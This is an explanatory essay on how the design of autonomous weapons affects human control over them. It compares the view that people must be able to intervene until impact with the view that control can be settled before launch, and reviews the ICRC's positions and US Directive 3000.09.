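# Controllability in the design of autonomous weapons

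## What makes a weapon controllable

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects targets and uses force against them without further human intervention. Governments have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They have not yet agreed on a protocol for autonomous weapons, although a group of government experts had reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument by November 2026, the Turkish broadcaster Anews reported. Much of the discussion is about control. A soldier controls a rifle largely by deciding whether to fire each shot, but nobody makes that decision for each shot of an autonomous weapon, so its designers have to build in much of the control beforehand. Controllability is the degree to which a weapon's design lets its users keep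 its effects within what they intend.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and many states use the definition above. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) also describes how these weapons work. Sensors on the weapon measure something in its surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed, sound, weight or a radar signal. The weapon has a "target profile", a generalised description of what it should attack, such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. When the reading fits the profile, the weapon fires or explodes. This does not require artificial intelligence. The definition includes landmines and some of the guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. It excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target that a person has already chosen.

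Sources disagree about whether autonomous weapons exist yet. The ICRC (2016) told states that weapons already in use could select and attack targets without human intervention. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, wrote that autonomous weapons generally did not exist, but his example of a fully autonomous one was the Harpy, an Israeli weapon already in service. The disagreement seems to be more about how widely to apply the word "autonomous" than about what the weapons do.

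The person who activates an autonomous weapon knows the target profile and, if the weapon is well designed, roughly where and for how long it will search. That person does not know which particular object will fit the profile, when that will happen, or exactly where. The ICRC (2019) observed that this uncertainty grows with the complexity of the task and the surroundings, and with the weapon's freedom of action in time and space.

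### The law that users have to satisfy

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs armed conflict, imposes duties on the people who plan, order and carry out attacks. The rule of distinction requires them to attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians, civilian objects, or fighters who are wounded or surrendering. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. A civilian truck can therefore be a lawful target while an army is using it to carry troops, and become protected again once that use ends.

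Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Under the rule on precautions in attack, attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practicable given the military and humanitarian circumstances. Another rule bans any weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires.

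These judgements concern a particular attack, but the user of an autonomous weapon has to make them without knowing the particulars. The ICRC concludes that when users activate the weapon, they must assess every strike it might make, whatever might trigger it, over the whole area and period in which it is active. On the ICRC's reading, a commander who activates a weapon against a certain type of troop carrier in a district where civilian vehicles could foreseeably trigger it has already launched an indiscriminate attack. Not all states read the law this way, and there is no agreement even on whether an "attack" with such a weapon begins at activation or only when something triggers it. On either reading, though, somebody has to think through the possible strikes in advance, and a person can only do that if there are not too many of them.

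### The properties that UNIDIR listed

Several properties of a weapon affect how controllable it is. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), gave an early list of eight parameters while examining the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British campaign group Article 36 had coined in 2013. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), a primer for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, condensed them into five design properties: predictability, operator understanding, geographic limits, time limits and mobility. The primer's list is tidier than the original, in which UNIDIR offered the parameters for discussion and raised doubts about most of them.

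The paper first discusses operator understanding, under the heading of the weapon's function. The operator and the commander need to know what the weapon does, what effects it has, and what the situation is on the ground, including what else is in the target area. UNIDIR worries that autonomy moves part of this assessment of context from people to the machine.

A weapon is predictable if it behaves as expected in the environment where its users deploy it. A system that is predictable over open sea may not be in a city, and it may surprise a commander even if its programmer can predict what it will do. UNIDIR also distinguishes the predictability of an action from that of its outcome. For example, a missile may turn towards a heat source as its designers intended without anyone having predicted that the source would be a bus.

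Geographic limits confine the weapon to a particular area or kind of setting. UNIDIR found the idea reasonable but asked whether it was realistic, since armed forces have always repurposed weapons. Time limits have treaty precedents in the 1907 Hague rules on unanchored sea mines and later CCW rules on anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. After the set time, the weapon would return to direct human control or its users would have to redeploy it. But users might simply reactivate it each time, and it is hard to see how anyone would verify that a weapon beyond communication range had stopped operating autonomously.

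One argument is that a stationary system defending one place against specific threats can have more autonomy than a weapon that travels in search of targets. But a stationary weapon still needs some standard for telling lawful targets from unlawful ones.

The remaining three parameters are the type of target (equipment or people), the standard of legal compliance to expect of a machine that will never be perfectly predictable, and the means of verifying that states keep to whatever norm they adopt. Horowitz and Scharre probably left out the last two because those concern rules and oversight more than engineering. The type of target is harder to set aside because designers fix it, at least in part, when they write the target profile. A profile for submarines is far less likely to match civilian objects than one for utility trucks.

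The five properties are not independent. UNIDIR says predictability depends largely on the weapon's function and on the space and time in which people use it, so there is less to predict when a weapon searches a smaller area for a shorter time. UNIDIR's list has no separate entry for stopping a weapon, although the paper mentions overriding or terminating an attack elsewhere. Article 36's *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) does include "a potential for timely intervention" among its key elements. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, in the 2012 version that Horowitz and Scharre summarise, calls for clear procedures by which trained operators can activate and deactivate system functions. Being able to stop a weapon does not mean that a person must approve each attack, and Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon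 Systems* that the directive, which the Pentagon updated in 2023, does not require such approval.

According to Scharre, effective control over an autonomous system means that the operator can accurately predict what the system will do in its environment, including the conditions under which it will fail, and can take corrective action when it does fail. Most of UNIDIR's properties help the operator predict the weapon's behavior, while a means of stopping the weapon allows corrective action. Limits on area and time also cap the damage when prediction has failed and the operator cannot take corrective action.

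### Three moments of control, and four weapons

People can exercise control over an autonomous weapon at three stages. During design and testing, engineers decide its target profile, its sensors, its longest possible flight, and whether it can receive commands. At activation, a commander or operator chooses where, when and against which enemy to use it. After launch, someone may be able to watch the weapon and stop it. Designers cannot know the particular place where the weapon will be used, and the commander knows that place only as it is at activation. Only an operator watching after launch can respond to a surprise, using whatever switches and radio links the designers provided. The main dispute in the field is how much control must depend on this last stage. Some hold that people must be able to intervene until impact, while others think control can be settled before launch.

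Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey that classifies weapons by their degree of human involvement, from most to least. At the first level, a person selects the target and initiates the attack. At the second, a program suggests targets and a person chooses among them. At the third, the program selects the target and a person must approve it. At the fourth, the program selects and engages the target, but a supervisor can abort the attack. At the fifth, no person is involved after activation.

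An artillery shell ranks at the top of a scale that measures who picks the target, because a person chooses the aim point and the moment of firing, and the shell selects nothing. Nobody can stop or redirect the shell once it has left the barrel, so nearly all the control lies in the decision to fire. Horowitz and Scharre note that this has been true of projectiles since people first threw rocks, and that only modern, advanced weapons have made it possible to abort or retarget a projectile in flight. A weapon can therefore get the highest score on this scale even if nobody can control it after launch.

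The American HARM (high-speed anti-radiation missile) is a fire-and-forget homing missile, which steers itself towards an enemy radar's emissions and needs no input after launch. By Scharre's figures it flies for about four and a half minutes, and its seeker has a narrow field of view, so the crew has to launch it at a known or likely radar. If they use it properly, it will engage only the radar they intended. Such missiles generally cannot be recalled, and a CNAS article (2023) repeats Scharre's comparison of them to a police dog sent after a suspect. A person still picks the target, and the design adds to this control by giving the missile little time or room to find another.

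A loitering munition is an expendable armed drone that flies over an area looking or waiting for a target. Operators steer some of these all the way to the strike, but the Harpy searches for radars and dives into one without further approval, which puts it at the fifth level. Its operators need to know only the general location of suspected radar sites. Scharre gives its endurance as more than two and a half hours, while CEPA's *Between Killer Robots and Flawless AI* gives up to nine. Either figure gives it at least thirty times as long as a HARM to find a target. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz describes a more recent design that flies to an area, turns on a seeker and looks for Russian tanks with software that classifies images. The decision to launch such a weapon is a judgement about radars or tanks in that area in general. Unlike a crew firing a HARM,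 the crew launching a Harpy mostly cannot consider whether a particular radar stands beside a block of flats.

Supervised defensive systems fire at incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft by themselves while an operator watches. Horowitz and Scharre report that at least 30 countries had them by 2015, because the warning time may be too short for a person to respond to each threat. People control these systems through the rules of engagement, by deciding whether to switch them on, and by switching them off when the situation no longer suits their use. They sit at the fourth level and are the only one of the four examples that routinely offers control at all three moments. Switching a system off is less useful when it works much faster than its supervisor can react, and Scharre notes that such a system may do a great deal of harm despite the supervision.

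### Accuracy, accountability and the repeated fault

A controllable weapon must select the right targets as well as strike them accurately. The ICRC distinguishes how reliably a weapon selects a target from how accurately it then strikes it. A weapon can accurately strike an ambulance that it selected by mistake. Controllability also depends on what a weapon can do when its selection fails. Scharre imagines the same radar seeker and targeting software in a HARM, a Harpy and two hypothetical drones that carry several missiles. Only one of the drones needs a person's approval before each strike. He then supposes that the software in all four starts to mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. The HARM can strike such an object only if it lies in the missile's narrow view during a short flight. The Harpy has hours to come across one but can destroy only one. The drone that needs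 approval gives its controller a chance to refuse, while the other can keep attacking until it runs out of ammunition.

Accountability differs from controllability because it concerns who answers for the damage afterwards. Horowitz and Scharre treat the two as separate concerns behind the demand for meaningful human control, along with the moral responsibility that people should keep for the use of force. A commander can be fully answerable for launching a weapon that nobody could then stop, and an army may have excellent control over its weapons but never investigate how it used them. The two are still related, because it is hard to blame a person for behaviour that nobody could have foreseen. Horowitz and Scharre's real-world case is the American Patriot air defence system. Early in the Iraq War in 2003, a failure of control led it to shoot down two friendly aircraft, killing the pilots.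 They cite the case to illustrate how responsibility for an erroneous engagement might fall on no one.

Autonomy adds the risk that many weapons will make the same mistake at once. Soldiers make mistakes too, perhaps more often than a good machine would, but Scharre argues that thousands of them are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. Identical weapons run identical software, so a flaw in one is likely to be in all of them. An average error rate does not show this risk. Suppose there are twenty engagements, each with a 1 per cent chance of hitting the wrong target. If the errors are independent, the expected number of wrong targets is 0.2, and the chance that all twenty go wrong is 0.01 to the power of twenty, which is effectively zero. If the errors all come from a single cause that is present 1 per cent of the time and spoils every engagement when it is, the expected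 number is still 0.2, but the chance of twenty wrong targets is 1 per cent.

Real cases will fall somewhere between the two, since weapons in different places will not all meet the conditions that expose a flaw. Shared flaws are not unique to autonomous weapons, since every HARM has the same seeker. But a crew that sees a HARM hit the wrong thing can stop firing, while a crew with twenty Harpies already in the air can stop launching more but may have no way to recall the rest.

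## The view that people must be able to intervene until impact

In May 2014, when governments began to discuss autonomous weapons under the CCW, Denise Garcia spoke to them for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics who want limits on military robots. The text of her speech, *Technical statement by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control* (2014), lists three minimum conditions for meaningful human control.

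First, the commander or operator needs "full contextual and situational awareness" of the area around the target, and must notice and react to any changes since the attack was planned. Second, that person must take an active mental part in the attack, which includes having enough time to think about what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what harm might follow, including by accident. Third, there must be "a means for the rapid suspension or abortion of the attack". The conditions depend on one another, since a person can make good use of an abort button only if they can see the target area and have time to think before the missile arrives.

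ICRAC's first condition covers any change since planning and has no cut-off, so a child who walks up to the target ten seconds before the strike counts as much as one who was there an hour earlier. ICRAC did not use the words "until impact".

ICRAC's reasons were largely based on the fact that war produces many situations nobody planned for. It argued that an autonomous weapon cannot adapt to them predictably, that an enemy could trick it into firing at the wrong things, and that nobody can test a weapon for circumstances nobody has anticipated. It also held that many targeting decisions, particularly a justified decision not to fire, require judgement that no calculation can replace. ICRAC also doubted that computers would learn to tell military from civilian objects in the foreseeable future. That doubt now looks dated, since some munitions identify tanks with image-recognition software.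 The point about testing is less dated because it does not depend on how good the sensors are.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, use a definition by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich to make the argument from surprise more exact. A commander controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order she can give such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if she gave the order and would not occur if she did not. Suppose she wants a Harpy, a radar-hunting loitering munition, to destroy a radar well away from civilians. If the enemy's radars are all fixed on bare hilltops, the order to launch will achieve this. If they are on trucks, the relevantly similar situations include some in which a truck has parked beside a school since the launch. The same order has a different result in those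 situations, so she lacks control in Himmelreich's sense. A working abort would give her a second order to use once she learned where the truck was. But the definition does not always require an abort, because the commander facing hilltop radars has control without it.

ICRAC made an exception for guns such as Phalanx and Mantis, which shoot down incoming missiles and shells. It thought these might be acceptable because they stay in one place, repeat a small set of programmed actions in uncluttered surroundings with little risk to civilians, and have people watching them constantly, ready to shut them down. Phalanx operators don't have time to deliberate about each incoming missile, so the exception in effect drops the second condition and keeps the third. That is hard to justify if all three are minimum requirements.

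### The duty to cancel an attack

The legal case for this view rests mainly on the duty to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the attack is unlawful. This duty comes from Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

A person can only suspend an attack that is already under way, so the duty to do so seems to continue after launch. The ICRC infers from this duty that instructions issued before an attack are never sufficient precautions on their own, and that attackers must keep gathering information during the attack as far as feasible. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that also teaches IHL, holds that armed forces cannot rely only on earlier estimates of civilian harm and must take account of changes on the ground. Someone who can neither observe an autonomous weapon nor communicate with it cannot do any of this.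 The ICRC concludes that designers need to build these weapons so that users can monitor the circumstances and, where appropriate, intervene and deactivate the weapon in time.

The usual reply is that the duty depends on what is apparent to the attacker and what the attacker can still do. The ICRC's online casebook states without qualification that an attack "must be cancelled" if it turns out to be prohibited, but the ICRC's position paper describes the duty as "doing everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack". The casebook's factors for judging feasibility include the protection of the attacker's own forces, the available alternatives, and the need to keep certain weapons for more important targets later. On this reading, a gunner who fires a shell and then sees a bus turn into the target street breaks no rule by failing to stop the shell.

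Suppose a crew launches a loitering munition to search for mobile radars for two hours. After ninety minutes, a radar truck pulls into the yard of a crowded hospital, where striking it would cause excessive harm. If the crew can see this and has a working data link to the munition, both readings require them to stop the attack. Now suppose the crew sees it through another drone's camera but has no link to the munition, or has neither a camera nor a link and hears about the hospital afterwards. On the narrow reading, they have not violated Article 57(2)(b) in either case, while on the broad reading they were already wrong to launch a weapon they could not stop.

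The narrow reading would let an army escape the duty by buying munitions without cameras or radios, since nothing would become apparent to their crews. The broad reading would outlaw artillery shells, unguided bombs and many homing missiles, which nobody can recall either. States that accepted the Protocol went on using all of these.

The ICRC avoids both results by relying on another duty, to take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons. Attackers cannot excuse a missing precaution on the grounds that their weapon made it impossible if they could feasibly have used another weapon that allowed it. One of the ICRC's examples is a weapon that selects and engages targets too fast for anyone to intervene. If another weapon would have allowed a person to intervene and reduce the harm to civilians, the attacker may have had to choose that one. In the hospital example, whether the crew met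 this duty depends on what else they could have launched. If they had a similar munition with a camera and a link, they probably should have used it. If the enemy was jamming every radio in the area, they may have had no such alternative, although they still had to consider whether to attack at all.

This reading is the most convincing of the three, but it supports a weaker requirement than holders of the view want. Under it, the ability to intervene is one precaution among several, and attackers may go without it when it isn't practicable. The ICRC also acknowledges that states disagree about which limits on design and use follow from existing law, which is one reason it wants new rules.

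### Amoroso and Tamburrini's rule

In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini proposed a rule in 2019 for choosing among the five levels of control that they had adapted from Sharkey. They refined the rule in 2021. They want human control to keep a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians, ensure that someone can be criminally responsible for a violation, and leave decisions about people's lives to a moral agent.

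In support of the first, Amoroso and Tamburrini cite image classifiers that mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. They argue that machines and people make different kinds of mistakes, so a person may catch an error that the machine misses even if the machine is better on average. The examples come from adversarial tests, in which researchers try to make the classifier fail. They are therefore weak evidence of how often such errors would occur by chance, but they are relevant to war, where an enemy would also try to make the weapon fail.

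In this view, the default is level one or two, at which a person chooses the target, with or without suggestions from a program. States could agree on exceptions as "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works, and the "then" part gives the level of control it needs. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects such as incoming shells, and its surroundings are sufficiently structured, then it needs only level four, at which a supervisor can override the weapon and abort its attack.

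Level three, at which a person must approve the program's choice, would be enough for targets that planners have already identified and mapped, because the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. It would also be enough for attacks on people or occupied vehicles on the high seas or in deserts where there are no civilians, because the operator can still check for anyone who is wounded or surrendering. Loitering, machine learning and swarming make a weapon less predictable, which counts in favour of the two highest levels. Amoroso and Tamburrini rule out level five, at which nobody is involved after activation, unless limits on space and time are so tight that targeting decisions can be reliably traced to a person.

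They restrict level four because they have limited trust in supervision. They argue that the supervisor's role becomes a formality as weapons get faster. People also tend to trust machines too much, and this "automation bias" gets worse when a person's only task is to override decisions the machine has already made.

The British Brimstone missile is a difficult case for the rule. If a pilot fires a salvo of homing missiles at a particular line of tanks and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, Amoroso and Tamburrini count this as level one, because a person has chosen the tanks. Brimstone can also search for targets inside a "kill box" marked out by the operator. The operator must be confident that the box contains valid targets, because the missile cannot loiter and would be wasted if there were none. But the missile finds the targets itself, and Amoroso and Tamburrini would not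 make an exception for this mode, although they call it borderline. They add that an earlier version, which had only the autonomous mode, was incompatible with the British rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force therefore had its missiles modified so that people could select targets with a laser. This shows an air force putting a person back into target selection, though it is a single case and rules of engagement are often stricter than the law.

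The modification let people choose the target, and Amoroso and Tamburrini's default is also designed to protect that choice. People can choose the target without being able to stop the missile afterwards. A missile that a pilot locks on to a tank and cannot recall still meets level one. Only level four includes an abort by definition. Amoroso and Tamburrini share ICRAC's objection to letting weapons find their own targets, but their rule does not guarantee that anyone can intervene until impact.

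### The ICRC's position since 2019

In a 2019 paper for the CCW's group of experts, the ICRC called supervision, intervention and the ability to deactivate a weapon "absolute minimum requirements" for countering the unpredictable consequences of autonomous weapons. It also said that the weapon's design must allow people to intervene in time.

On 12 May 2021 the ICRC recommended that states adopt binding rules on autonomous weapons. It asked them to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and autonomous weapons that target people. For all others, it proposed a combination of limits. The weapons could be used only against targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and only in situations without civilians. There would also be limits on the duration, area and scale of their use, and a requirement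 for human supervision with "timely intervention and deactivation". Scharre told Defense One (2021) that many states were likely to be guided by this position.

The March 2026 version of the ICRC's position paper keeps both bans and the list of limits, but qualifies the part about intervention. Users should be able to supervise the weapon, intervene in time and deactivate it "to the maximum extent feasible". Where this is not feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy itself or disable its own firing mechanism. The ICRC would thus accept some weapons that nobody can stop, as long as they meet the other limits and eventually make themselves harmless. This is a weaker demand than the "absolute minimum" of 2019. A self-destruct timer would not protect a bus that drives up before the time runs out. Its passengers would depend on the other limits, above all the rule against using the weapon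 where civilians are present.

Amoroso and Tamburrini read the ICRC's 2021 position as requiring level four for weapons that attack objects. Under the 2026 wording, a level-five weapon could also qualify. They had already criticised the ICRC's proposal as too open because it permits whatever it does not ban or limit, whereas theirs forbids whatever states have not agreed to allow.

The ICRC has some evidence that supervision is practicable. It reports that almost all present autonomous weapons are supervised in real time by a human operator who can intervene, and that mines are the main exception. But many of these weapons are fixed in place, and most operate where there are no civilians, so they are the easiest to supervise. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, drew a similar distinction in a November 2026 interview with the news agency AFP, reposted as Head Topics' *Red Cross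 calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*. He said that crews on warships oversee their missile defences without approving each strike, and that the risks of this are relatively limited on the high seas. He was more worried about loitering munitions that search for radars, because they might strike one on infrastructure that civilians also use.

The ICRC repeated its call twice more in 2026. In August, its president and the UN secretary-general said in a joint statement that their concerns were unchanged but "the risks have intensified" (quoted in ABC News, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*). In November, a CCW conference gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the ICRC regretted this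 and again asked for the two bans and for restrictions on other autonomous weapons.

### A veto or an off switch

People who want control after launch do not all want the same kind. In its closing statement to the 2014 meeting, ICRAC (2014) asked for humans to be "always in meaningful control of targeting and engagement decisions", and it objected to machines deciding to use even non-lethal force. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control during use, and that autonomous systems may have to work at human speed. Where the targets are objects, the ICRC asks only for a supervisor who can intervene and switch the weapon off, not for a person to approve every strike.

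Views on whether an off switch is enough differ partly because people object to autonomous weapons for different reasons. An off switch does not answer the objection that a machine should never decide whether a person dies, because the machine still decides whenever the supervisor does nothing. It may be enough if the worry is that the weapon will hit the wrong thing, provided the supervisor can see the mistake coming and has time to act. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people but applies a looser standard to those that target objects.

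An operator who can veto individual engagements has more options than one who can only switch off the whole system. Suppose an air defence system protecting a base is tracking twelve incoming objects, and the operator realises that one is a friendly aircraft. With a veto over each engagement, the operator can spare the aircraft and let the system engage the other eleven objects. If the only control is a switch for the whole system, the operator must either risk the aircraft or leave the base undefended.

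A weapon that needs a person's approval to attack will not attack if its data link fails, so an enemy can disable it by jamming the link. If the weapon instead attacks unless someone vetoes it, it will carry on when the link is jammed, and nobody can stop it. Designers could make this second weapon break off its attack whenever it loses the link, but then jamming would disable it too.

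## The view that control can be settled before launch

Horowitz and Scharre wrote their 2015 primer partly in reply to ICRAC. They proposed two tests for any standard of human control. First, the standard must not rule out weapons that armed forces already use without controversy, especially those that make civilian casualties less likely, because governments would never adopt such a standard. Second, it should identify what is new about autonomy. Campaigners for a ban said they were worried about future weapons, and a standard that ruled out much of the present arsenal would not distinguish those weapons from existing ones.

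In their view, ICRAC's conditions fail both tests. Commanders have attacked without full knowledge of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and a rule that every attack must be stoppable would outlaw "whole classes of weapons dating back to the sling and stone". If people have almost never had control in ICRAC's sense, we learn little about autonomy from its absence in an autonomous weapon.

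Horowitz and Scharre looked at how people control weapons now. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have seconds to decide, has only information from sensors and computers, and leaves the steering to a computer in the missile. A pilot who bombs a fixed target may have had no part in choosing it, because lawyers, staff officers and commanders did that beforehand. Horowitz and Scharre count both as human control. As a contrast, they describe a person who sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light comes on, without any information about the target or the consequences.

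Horowitz and Scharre concluded that control consists of three things: people make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that the attack is lawful; and engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and armed forces have trained its operators, so that the operators have effective control over its use. The third matters most for fire-and-forget missiles. In their view, a crew controls a missile it cannot recall if the crew understands how the missile will behave in a given environment and what its limits are.

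An army can meet all three requirements before launch. The primer dismisses requirements to abort or retarget a launched weapon because they "lack feasibility and precedent in warfare". But it also says that some modern weapons allow both, which is hard to reconcile with that objection unless it means only that nobody has ever required this of every weapon. In that case the claim about precedent is true, but feasibility depends more on a weapon's flight time and data link than on history.

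### What the precedent of the projectile proves

A gun crew and a Harpy crew may both be unable to call back what they have fired, but only the gun crew has chosen a specific place to hit. The shell will land roughly where they aimed it, even if something changes there in the meantime. The Harpy's crew has chosen only a kind of target and an area to search.

An abort would therefore let the gunners reverse a decision to fire if circumstances changed after launch, but it would give the Harpy's crew their first chance to consider the particular target. The long history of projectiles shows that armies have accepted being unable to reverse a decision to fire. That history has little bearing on the Harpy's case, because rocks and shells do not select their own targets.

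ICRAC could also have repaired its standard by requiring a means of abort only for weapons that select their own targets. This narrower rule would exempt slings, shells and most homing missiles, so it would pass the first of Horowitz and Scharre's tests much more easily. It would do well on the second too, because selecting targets after launch is what autonomy adds. The primer's argument works against a requirement that covers all weapons, which is how many advocates had framed it, but it doesn't defeat the narrower rule.

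Better precedents would be accepted weapons that selected their own targets and that nobody could recall. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) describes several American candidates. The CBU-105 bomb releases 40 small munitions, each of which uses laser and infrared sensors to find an armoured vehicle. US forces used it in Iraq in 2003, but they had picked which group of vehicles to attack, and the munitions covered at most about 15 acres. CAPTOR, a mine the US fielded in 1979, sat on the deep ocean floor and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. It did not attack surface ships, and there were no civilian objects at that depth.

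Two other weapons searched much more widely. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the 1980s flew to an enemy ship's expected position and then searched the area the ship could have reached in the meantime. Nobody used it in combat, and it is no longer in service. LOCAAS, which the US developed after the 1991 Gulf War, could fly 70 miles and search 62 square miles for hidden missile launchers. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially over larger areas or longer flights. According to CNAS, a data link could have solved the problem, but it would have made the weapon more expensive and created a new vulnerability.

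These cases give the view only limited support. The weapons that forces came to rely on searched either a small area around targets that people had chosen or areas with no civilians. CNAS presents LOCAAS as proof of American caution, which seems fair. But it also means that the Pentagon didn't think pre-launch control was enough for a working weapon that would search for targets over land with no link to its operators.

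Because an autonomous weapon differs from a shell, the precedent argument supports a narrower conclusion than its proponents wanted. It shows that a weapon is not uncontrollable merely because it cannot be aborted. Control before launch can be enough when the decision to launch settles what the weapon will hit about as firmly as aiming a gun does. This is close to Himmelreich's test, under which a commander has control over a strike on fixed hilltop radars but may lack it when the radars are on trucks.

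It can be hard to tell whether a launch decision has settled the target. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones now hunt for them one by one, it is no longer clear that the commander chose these targets, even though neither the drones nor the order has changed since launch.

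### Directive 3000.09 as a design specification

The US Department of Defense has turned the view that control can be settled before launch into instructions for engineers. Its directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023 version) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Just Security, American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level varies with the environment. The directive gives more specific requirements after this phrase.

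Developers must first test the weapon to show that it works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. They must also look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. If they change the software after the first operational tests, they must test again to check that the change has not weakened any critical safety feature. Because testing will miss some problems, they must also show, before the weapon enters service, that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour that turns up later.

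The weapon must also complete its engagements within a time and an area that fit the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must terminate the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. A munition without a data link can't receive that input, so its designers have to make it terminate the engagement by itself.

This rule sets no maximum time or area, so an hour over a city would satisfy it if the commander intended it. It also has no effect while the weapon stays inside its limits. When the radar truck in the earlier example pulls into a hospital yard, the munition is still in its area with half an hour left, so the rule would not make it break off. The directive does require designers to account for risks to "non-targets", but it leaves them to decide how.

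Trained operators must readily understand the weapon's interface, which should make clear what they have to do and what the system will do by itself. It must give them transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. Under the definitions, weapons that let an operator intervene and terminate engagements are one kind of autonomous weapon, which implies that there can be others. This suggests that the requirement for deactivation procedures does not mean someone must always be able to switch the weapon off after launch.

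The directive comes closest to requiring an abort in the ethical principles for AI that it incorporates. One of these commits the department to building AI capabilities with "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". An AI-guided munition that nobody can reach after launch is hard to reconcile with that principle. The Pentagon could reply that it can withdraw that model of munition from service, or that the munition can detect a fault and disable itself, and the wording allows either reading.

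Officials must also review most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve each time. A substantial change to the algorithms, the mission, the environment, the targets or the expected countermeasures requires a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the whole process if there is an urgent military need.

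One exemption from the Pentagon's full review covers supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles or ships with people on board by firing at objects such as incoming missiles. A similar system without a supervisor would need the review if it used lethal force. The Pentagon doesn't require that anyone be able to intervene, but it exempts some weapons from the full review when someone can.

American officials sometimes describe the policy differently. In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this. CNAS had already corrected this misreading in 2021, noting that the directive sets up a process for senior leaders to approve fully autonomous weapons.

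A specification like this is very useful if reviewers enforce it, but it is hard for outsiders to judge how strictly they do. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials have repeatedly declined to say which weapons have gone through the review. The directive also excludes mines and unguided munitions, and Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that it does not bind the CIA.

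### The 2012 and 2023 versions, and the update ordered in 2026

Like its successor, the Department of Defense's original directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), aimed to reduce failures that could lead a weapon to attack something its users did not intend. The Pentagon made minor changes in 2017 and reissued the directive on 25 January 2023. By then Horowitz was running the Pentagon office that receives requests for review. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that he had said during the revision that the directive's "fundamental approach" was still sound.

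The new version is 24 pages long, up from 15. Breaking Defense found that it added ethical principles, a flowchart for deciding which weapons need review and a working group to help with the reviews, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. An official told the Department of Defense's news service that it was "a clarification, not a major change". Lawfare also judged it substantively close to the original, and Human Rights Watch, which wanted a ban, complained that it had similar shortcomings.

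The 2023 revision made one change that matters for controllability. The 2012 text, as CNAS quotes it, required a weapon to complete its engagements within a time frame that fitted its users' intentions, or else stop or seek operator input. The 2023 text adds a geographic area and other environmental and operational constraints, so the rule would now cover a munition that drifted over the wrong district within its allotted time, which the old wording did not. The revision also dropped "human" before "operator" in this passage, but this is less alarming than it looks because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

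The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security, ordered the Secretary of War, as the administration calls the secretary of defense, to issue an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. President Trump issued the memorandum on 5 June 2026, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), so the deadline was 3 September. The press does not seem to have reported the update by early December, so the 2023 version is probably still in force, though the Pentagon could have changed it without the press noticing.

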